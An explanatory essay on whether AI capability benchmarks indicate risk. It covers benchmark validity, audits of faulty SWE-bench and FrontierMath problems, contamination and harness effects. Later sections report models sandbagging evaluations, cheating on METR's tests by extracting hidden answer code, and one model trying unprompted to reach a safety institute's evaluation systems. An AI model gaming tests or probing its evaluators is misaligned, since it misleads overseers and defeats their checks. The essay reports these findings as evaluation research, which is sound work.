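# Do capability benchmarks tell us how risky an AI model is?

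## What has to hold for a benchmark score to say anything about risk?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Nearly all the models at issue are large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. The tester gives the model each task, marks its reply by the rule, and reports one figure for the whole set, usually the percentage correct. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers. Free-text answers are harder to mark, so the marker is often a second language model with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer has to contain. Evaluation is a broader term that covers any structured test of a model, including probing by experts and trials with human participants.

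The Virology Capabilities Test is one such benchmark. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model.

Developers, government testers and lawmakers all rely on scores when they decide how dangerous a model may be. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company called the step precautionary and provisional, and cited continued improvement in knowledge related to such weapons as one reason for it (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually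 measure the risk*). Other developers also added safeguards that year because their pre-release tests had not ruled out meaningful help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts. The EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk (Reuel, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*).

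Automated benchmarks appeal mostly for practical reasons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, names two advantages, scale and consistency, in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Software can run the same test in the same way on any number of models, and can do so before the public has access to them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though it notes that they cannot serve every purpose. Trials with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, and new models come out faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes predicting the outcome of such trials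 from benchmark scores, at least for minor new versions, and keeping the trials themselves for spot checks and for cases where the prediction crosses a preset threshold.

Automated marking is convenient, but the Network acknowledges that testers who use it drift towards testing whatever a machine can mark.

### Capability, propensity, uplift and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when testers set it up and prompt it to do its best, while its propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email may never do so unprompted, and most benchmarks relevant to danger measure only capability. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe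 medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the model and comparing the results. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

The percentage of questions a model answers correctly doesn't measure how likely the model is to cause harm or how severe that harm would be. Even safety benchmarks rarely measure these things. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied wholly or mainly on pass/fail proportions, while only 36 distinguished between degrees of severity. They also point out that better performance can mean worse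 safety. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, released in 2019, and could therefore contribute to the design of a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

So a capability score is at most a proxy for risk. Whether it is a good one depends on what connects the score to the risk.

### From score to harm in four steps

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of virology questions correctly. Concluding that the model has made a deliberate epidemic more likely takes four inferences, each of which can fail for its own reasons: from score to capability, from capability to performance in real conditions, from performance to uplift, and from uplift to harm.

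Inferring capability from the score means taking the 90% as evidence of a command of practical virology. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can produce the same score from memory. Multiple-choice formats leave room for shortcuts, and a model with internet access may find the answers online. A score as high as 90% also raises the problem of saturation, where the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. If three successive models score 90, 91 and 92%, the third may be slightly or vastly more capable than the first, and the scores don't show which. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) accepts only benchmarks on which the top models still score well below the maximum.

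The score can also be too low if testers are poor at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance in a test, for example by rewording the instructions or letting it use more computation on each answer. Elicitation can also inflate the score if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, because the prompts are then fitted to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests splitting a benchmark into three sets: two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning, and the remainder for the final score alone. In experiments, models have sometimes performed below their capability on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and a tester who sees only a low score may mistake it for inability.

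Even if a model has the capability a benchmark is meant to measure, it may perform differently in real conditions. Whoever writes a test question has described the failed experiment, left out most of the irrelevant details and made sure that an answer exists. Laboratory work can go on for weeks, and the person describing the problem to the model may not know which details matter. The Virology Capabilities Test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a misuse from beginning to end. A score can understate what a user could get from the same model if the user has a better scaffold (also called a harness) than the testers had, meaning the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It can also overstate this, because the developer's safeguards may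 block answers that the testers got with those safeguards switched off.

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who use the model with people who work without it, and a benchmark has no such comparison group. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a disagreement over what benchmark scores imply. AI models score in the top 1% of entrants to the Biology Olympiad, and some people infer that they could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu. Others answer that such tests reward facts anyone could have looked up. A trial could settle the disagreement. If people succeeded at a high rate both with and without AI, that would be bad news, but it would also mean that the AI added little and that safeguards on models would do little to reduce the danger. Uplift also depends on the user. A trained virologist may already know what the model could tell them, while a novice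 may fail to ask the right question or recognise a good answer.

The step from uplift to harm is the longest, and very little of it depends on the model. Someone has to want to cause harm, obtain the materials, avoid detection and succeed at the parts of the work where advice doesn't help. Companies that synthesise DNA can make this harder by screening orders for dangerous sequences, and health authorities can limit the damage by tracing contacts and stockpiling vaccines. Critics often object that biology benchmarks miss the bottlenecks real attackers face, and that only trials in real laboratories would show what AI changes. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that such trials would be the strongest evidence, but argues that other tests still have a lesser but important role. Even a perfect laboratory trial, though, would show only what AI enables people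 to do, not how many of them would use that ability to kill.

The argument depends on four inferences, so it is less certain than any one of them. If, hypothetically, each had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A model isn't necessarily safe if an inference fails, because the failure may come from something like bad elicitation, which removes the evidence of a danger but not the danger itself.

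The argument from a low score is shorter, but it depends entirely on two conditions. Testers must have elicited the model's capabilities well, and the questions it fails must be ones that any useful assistant to a bioweapons project would have to answer. If both hold, there is little need to reason about attackers.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and educational testers faced the same problem with people long ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. The glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines the error of measurement as the difference between a test-taker's score and their true score. Part of that difference comes from which questions happen to be on the test. For a proportion *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).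 A model that gets 90% on 107 questions therefore has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. This formula treats the questions as independent draws from a large pool, which makes most benchmarks look more precise than they are. Models also vary from one run to the next. Reuel and colleagues assessed the quality of a number of popular benchmarks and found that almost none gave readers a way to tell signal from noise.

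A perfectly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so the interpretation of its scores must also be valid. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as the educational testing profession does, as the degree to which evidence and theory support a reading of the scores for a given use. Under this definition, validity is a property of a claim, and the same test can support one claim but not another. The paper quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

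Salaudeen and colleagues' running example is a system that solves, say, 15 out of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One person concludes that the system can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook. Another concludes that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. They call textbook accuracy a criterion, something one can measure directly, and the Olympiad problems overlap enough with the textbook to make the first inference reasonable. Reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that one can observe only through stand-ins. It includes common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems give little evidence about either. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what testers measured.

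The kinds of validity are different questions to put to that gap:

- Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole of what the claim is about. Olympiad problems cover competition mathematics well and everyday reasoning hardly at all.
- Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the property that the test is named after. If "reasoning" is the label, the score should reflect all the parts of reasoning and nothing else.
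- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same property. Systems that do well on Olympiad problems should also do well when experts assess their mathematical reasoning by other means.
- Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of other properties. If Olympiad scores rose and fell just as closely with a test of memorisation, nobody could say which of the two they measured.
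- Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome outside the test, such as the system's later accuracy on the algebra textbook.

Content, convergent and discriminant validity mostly concern the inference from score to capability. Predictive validity can support inferences beyond capability, and it does not require agreement on what the test measures. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that if Olympiad accuracy reliably forecast textbook accuracy, people could use it for that purpose while still disagreeing about what "mathematical reasoning" means. Similarly, a virology score that reliably forecast uplift in laboratory trials would help in judging danger even if nobody could say what understanding virology amounts to. But somebody would have to run the trials first to find out whether the score forecasts uplift.

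In practice, claims usually go beyond the evidence. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% on it, under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel doubts that the score is good evidence of such reasoning, because the questions cover only three subjects and a model can pick the right option without reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

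Benchmark questions are a poor match for the claim "this model is dangerous", because that claim also depends on attackers, defences and consequences, which no set of questions contains. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists how well tests before release predict risk after it as an open problem. The Center itself tests models for dangers in cybersecurity and biology.

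## Do benchmarks measure the capabilities they name?

Benchmarks tend to have broader names than their contents justify. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had made this mistake with ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises. The field treated them as measures of general visual or linguistic understanding, although each was a finite collection assembled for a particular purpose.

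In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how common such problems are. They screened 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model discarded the off-topic articles, leaving 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it was scored and what its makers claimed afterwards. GSM8K, for instance, was meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, used grade-school word problems, and gave a point when the final answer matched exactly.

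Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, typically for concepts like "harmlessness". Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some invented ones, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Borrowed questions can also distort a score. AIME, an American school contest, bars calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

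Just over half of the reviewed benchmarks (53.4%) came with evidence of construct validity. That figure includes evidence of any kind, even the makers' own suggestion that their design captures what users want, so the share with good evidence is presumably smaller. But a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The percentages are also imprecise. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and counts every benchmark once, however widely developers report it. For the benchmarks that developers do report, the best evidence comes from audits in 2026.

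### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before a human fixed it, and writes its own fix. The fix must then pass a set of automated tests that the model hasn't seen, some checking that the problem is gone and others that nothing else has broken. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from an older, messier one. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 problems for quality, and that OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems in the final set.

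By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for things that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a model that solves the problem correctly but gives its function a different name fails.

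The auditors judged 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined to be broken. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because the auditors looked only at problems a strong model kept failing, and unfair problems are more common among those. Nobody audited the other 362 in the same way, so 16% is a minimum. It is already higher than the 5 to 10% previously estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

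If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved about 97% of the sound ones. Faults that reject correct answers therefore make models look weaker than they are. They are not a reason to dismiss a high score, and they are more of a problem for a developer who cites a low score as proof that a model is safe. A high score can still mislead, because a model can pass a faulty problem by guessing the function name or remembering it. A score above 83.6% would be a sign that something like this had happened. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible.

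OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 broken (27.4%), and engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some of the broken tasks can inflate a model's score because their tests are so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged that 9.4% of all 731 tasks had this fault, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

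The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 of those 80.3 points must come from tasks that the auditors considered broken. The score alone doesn't show whether a model earned those points by writing a good fix, guessing what the tests required, or writing an incomplete fix that passed.

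Benchmarks can contain many errors even in mathematics, which should be easier to mark because an answer is either right or wrong. FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours or more. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share rose after people checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the 350 problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of 50 were corrected or removed. Here too the errors had mostly made models look less capable than they were. Correcting them raised scores and left the rankings of models broadly similar, according to Epoch posts relayed in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors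 in 42% of problems*.

Even a benchmark with no faulty questions can cover only part of the capability it names. About 90% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour to fix, and annotators thought that only three would take more than four hours. Epoch AI therefore describes it as a test of simple edits to existing code. Even on these edits, a pass can mislead. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass.

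### Contamination and shortcuts

The SWE-bench problems and their human fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. To test what three other models had memorized, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem with its fix and tests, and 15 turns of conversation to question them. All three (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. In the worst cases, another model checked whether GPT-5 had leaked the answer.

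Memorization helps most on the unfair problems. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it after mentioning in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A good engineer who didn't remember the release notes could write a working fix and still fail the tests. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. Its experiment shows that models have memorized some of the problems, but not how much this raises their scores. Measuring that would require fresh problems of the same difficulty.

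Keeping the questions private is the usual defence, and FrontierMath has published only 12 of its 338. However, Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the questions.

A model can also earn points without the skill, and without having seen the answer in training, if the answer is available in the test environment. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The environment contained the projects' complete version history, including changes made after the bug report, and the model read the human fix there. To prevent this, Epoch deletes the later history before each run and cuts off network access.

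Removing one answer key doesn't always help. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, about 71 hours when it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answers. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for this behaviour had tried to cheat.

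Those runs are invalid as a test of software engineering, but anyone assessing risk has reason to look at them more closely. One model the Institute tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the Institute's own evaluation systems. Although this is poor evidence of the capability the test was named after, it is some evidence of hacking ability and fairly direct evidence of propensity, since nobody had told the model to do it.

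### How testers run the test

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the causes. One cause, the wording of the prompt, matters less than it used to, at least on simple benchmarks. When Epoch tried several prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's models on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on a test of that size.

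The scaffold matters far more when the model has to act and not just answer. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In February 2026, Epoch improved its scaffold, environments and limits on text length, and reported that the same models scored significantly higher.

A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Anyone may host an openly published model, and testers often rent access from such hosts. Epoch compared hosts by running one such model, GLM-4.6, on GPQA-Diamond. It scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, or rejected requests because there were too many. Epoch counted all of these as wrong answers in this comparison, though it doesn't do so for the scores it publishes. A less careful tester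 could easily mistake such faults for a weakness in the model. The faults affected newer models more than established ones.

Developers also change their methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on SWE-bench Verified, traces these changes. Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 problems for one model and all 500 for the next, switched reasoning off and later on again, and averaged over 5 attempts, then 25, then 5. OpenAI ran 477 problems. Some of these differences matter more than others. Epoch leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, and calculated that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score by a tenth of a point. Averaging over more attempts makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down. Differences in tools and reasoning can change a score substantially.

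The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its Standard result with reasoning at maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*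 (2026) describes the same effect, which OpenAI saw with the previous model in July.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which was used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

A common harness is therefore the right choice for comparing models, as Epoch recommends. The 99.9% figure is more relevant for judging what a model makes possible, because someone who wants to misuse a model will not restrict themselves to the tester's software. But Epoch warns that a harness built for one model can end up fitted to the test. This seems less of a concern for the Adapter than for a harness full of hints, because the Adapter's two features look general enough to be useful outside puzzle games.

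### Small samples and full marks

Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/43), or about 0.076. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 percentage points, in each direction, so the model's success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anything from 35% to 65%. Halving that margin would take four times as many problems, or 172, and an expert has to write each one.

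Two models that scored 50% and 60% on separate sets of this size would be statistically indistinguishable. If both take the same problems, a tester can measure the difference more precisely by comparing their results problem by problem, because both face the same hard ones. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and reports the standard error. Repeating the test averages out the variation between runs, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which questions were included. The margin of error also assumes that questions were drawn at random, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling.

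When a model scores near the maximum, a benchmark can barely distinguish it from a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and presents the benchmark as saturated. Two of the 43 problems are public and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41, so 98% is consistent with 40 correct answers. An exact binomial calculation puts the plausible success rate between 87% and almost 100%. There is little doubt that Astra can solve problems of this kind, but a better model could get only one more problem right.

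A benchmark can also saturate well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified has about 82 faulty problems, so a model that could fix every bug in the set might still score only about 84%. Progress on the benchmark slowed as scores approached that level, and anyone who took this for a slowdown in the models' abilities would have been falsely reassured by an effect of the faulty problems.

### What would justify the word "reasoning"?

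Would a high score on a benchmark with a good set-up and thousands of sound questions that no model has seen justify the claim that a model can reason? *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what it takes for a test to measure a construct.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom gives the most demanding account. He holds that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This explains why contamination undermines a benchmark. If one model outscores another on a coding benchmark because it saw more of the answers in training, exposure caused the difference, and the benchmark isn't measuring coding skill. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving in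 ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but nothing yet that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. A strict follower of Borsboom could reply that nobody should then speak of measuring capabilities in models at all. Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, because people find terms like "reasoning" useful for predicting what models will do.

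Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, asked whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Salaudeen and colleagues start from the same question, which can be answered without deciding whether reasoning exists. Freiesleben sees the advantage of this approach but objects that it makes validity very broad, covering even the ethical consequences of using a test. The approach also offers little help in working out what the test measures.

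He prefers the oldest of the three, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, which consists of its expected relations to other constructs and to observable things. Someone who wanted to test models for reasoning would have to draw up this network before writing any questions. Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted classification of human mental abilities. It breaks reasoning down into narrow tasks, such as solving syllogisms or continuing a sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...), and relates it to other abilities such as working memory.

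The researcher then builds a benchmark for each narrow task and checks its validity, for instance by comparing it with an independent benchmark for the same task. A weighted average of the task scores gives the score for reasoning. Finally the researcher checks, over many models, whether the scores relate to one another as the network predicts. Reasoning should go up with working memory and have nothing to do with emotional intelligence. (How far scores on different benchmarks really do move together is a question of its own.)

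Some studies suggest that language models can do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which the human theory doesn't predict. Either the tests are poor or the theory doesn't fit language models, and we can't tell which from the data. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark developers are only starting to learn how to validate them. That is reasonable after the audits of 2026, but the theory may also be wrong for language models. It describes people, and abilities may not be related in a language model as they are in a human being. Freiesleben acknowledges this, but defends starting from the human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the researchers intend.

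Borsboom's followers also object that no amount of correlation shows what a test measures. Freiesleben answers that if something real causes the scores, it will also produce the expected correlations, so looking for them is at least a necessary check. If there is no such cause, he thinks a good fit still gives partial grounds for using the vocabulary of human psychology.

For judging danger, Messick and Kane's question seems the most important. A regulator does not need to know whether a model reasons, as long as there is good evidence about what models with such scores enable people to do. Freiesleben says that his own account would need to draw on theirs to address the legal or ethical implications of scores. Cronbach and Meehl's approach is more useful earlier, for finding bad tests. If an independent bug-fixing benchmark had given conflicting results with SWE-bench Verified for the same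 models, that would have been a reason to check for memorised answers.

### Can benchmarks be repaired?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's October interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. He gives his reasons in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay with almost the same title on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

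Hardt accepts nearly all the critics' points, including that developers game benchmarks and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. But he notes that benchmarks still drove a decade of progress in image recognition. His explanation is that although a model's accuracy on one set of images was a bad guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, the better model on the first was usually better on the second. Researchers tested whether rankings carry over in this way with ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that they made as unlike ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

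Today's rankings can be unreliable, as can today's scores. Hardt says that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet period does not extend to the benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models. In the ImageNet period, everybody trained on the same data. Now each developer trains on its own collection from the internet, so a worse model can rank higher because its training data happened to prepare it better for the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking also has the same difficulties as combining votes in an election, and adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the models at the top. The FrontierMath rankings stayed roughly the same after 42% of the problems were corrected, but that was a single benchmark in a single subject.

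Even a reliable ranking would answer only part of the question about risk. It could usefully show that a new model is no more capable than one that has been in public use for a year without disaster, but not that either model is below some level of danger.

To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt proposes briefly training every model on the same task-relevant material just before the test. He is less hopeful about using models to grade answers, because they favour their own. Statistical corrections exist, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the one grading it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

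Other repairs are more ordinary. In a checklist for benchmark makers, Bean and colleagues recommend first defining what to measure, then testing separately for other skills that affect the score, such as keeping to a required answer format, and sampling questions that represent the whole task. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark. This costs more, though checking seems to have become cheaper, since AI agents did much of the searching for faults in the audit of SWE-bench Pro.

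The field put up with weak tests for so long because researchers could still use them to compete. argmin's *Benchmarking Culture* describes machine learning as a field with no foundation beyond evaluation, in which a researcher claims that a method predicts something, shares the data and code, and others try to beat the result. This contest needs only an agreed set of questions and a score, so a benchmark can serve it without measuring anything in particular. A decision about safety, however, depends on what the score means.

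*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations, rather than developers, test models before release using one published method. They would add a second result using the developer's own harness if the developer wanted one. The proposal is based on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Manufacturers attacked it at first, saying its tests were so severe that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

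## Do different capabilities rise and fall together?

Each benchmark covers one kind of task, and nobody can write a test for every skill that might make a model dangerous. If capabilities rise and fall together, these gaps matter less, because evaluators could roughly estimate a model's untested skills from its scores in mathematics and coding. But if capabilities are independent, a model could look mediocre on every published benchmark and still be unusually good at something harmful.

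To find out, researchers build a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In the simplest analysis, they rank the models on two benchmarks and measure how well the rankings match. The result, called a rank correlation, is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in mathematics, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in coding. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, and the correlation is 0.8. Ranks are safer to compare than raw scores because going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may take much less improvement than going from 85% to 95%.

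Forty benchmarks make 780 pairs, too many to read one by one. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises them. After putting all the scores on the same scale, it finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and PCA also gives the share of the table's total variance that it accounts for. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Four benchmarks that correlate at 0.9 give 92.5%. Four uncorrelated benchmarks still give 25%, so the percentage means little without the number of benchmarks. Factor analysis is a related method for explaining only the variation that the benchmarks share.

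When a single component or factor accounts for much of the variance and every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction, researchers call it a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, after observing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. He also warns that a general factor is a statistical pattern, and finding one doesn't show that a single ability causes it.

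### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most cells in a table of this kind are empty, because nobody bothers to run old, easy benchmarks on new models or new, hard ones on old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They devised a way to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale anyway, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is:

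expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is a slope, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. With a slope of 4, the scores should be 98% and 2%. A benchmark has a steep slope when its tasks are all about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

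The method resembles item response theory, which uses the same kind of curve for the chance that a test-taker answers a single question correctly, but it replaces the question with a whole benchmark. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models' scores link those benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

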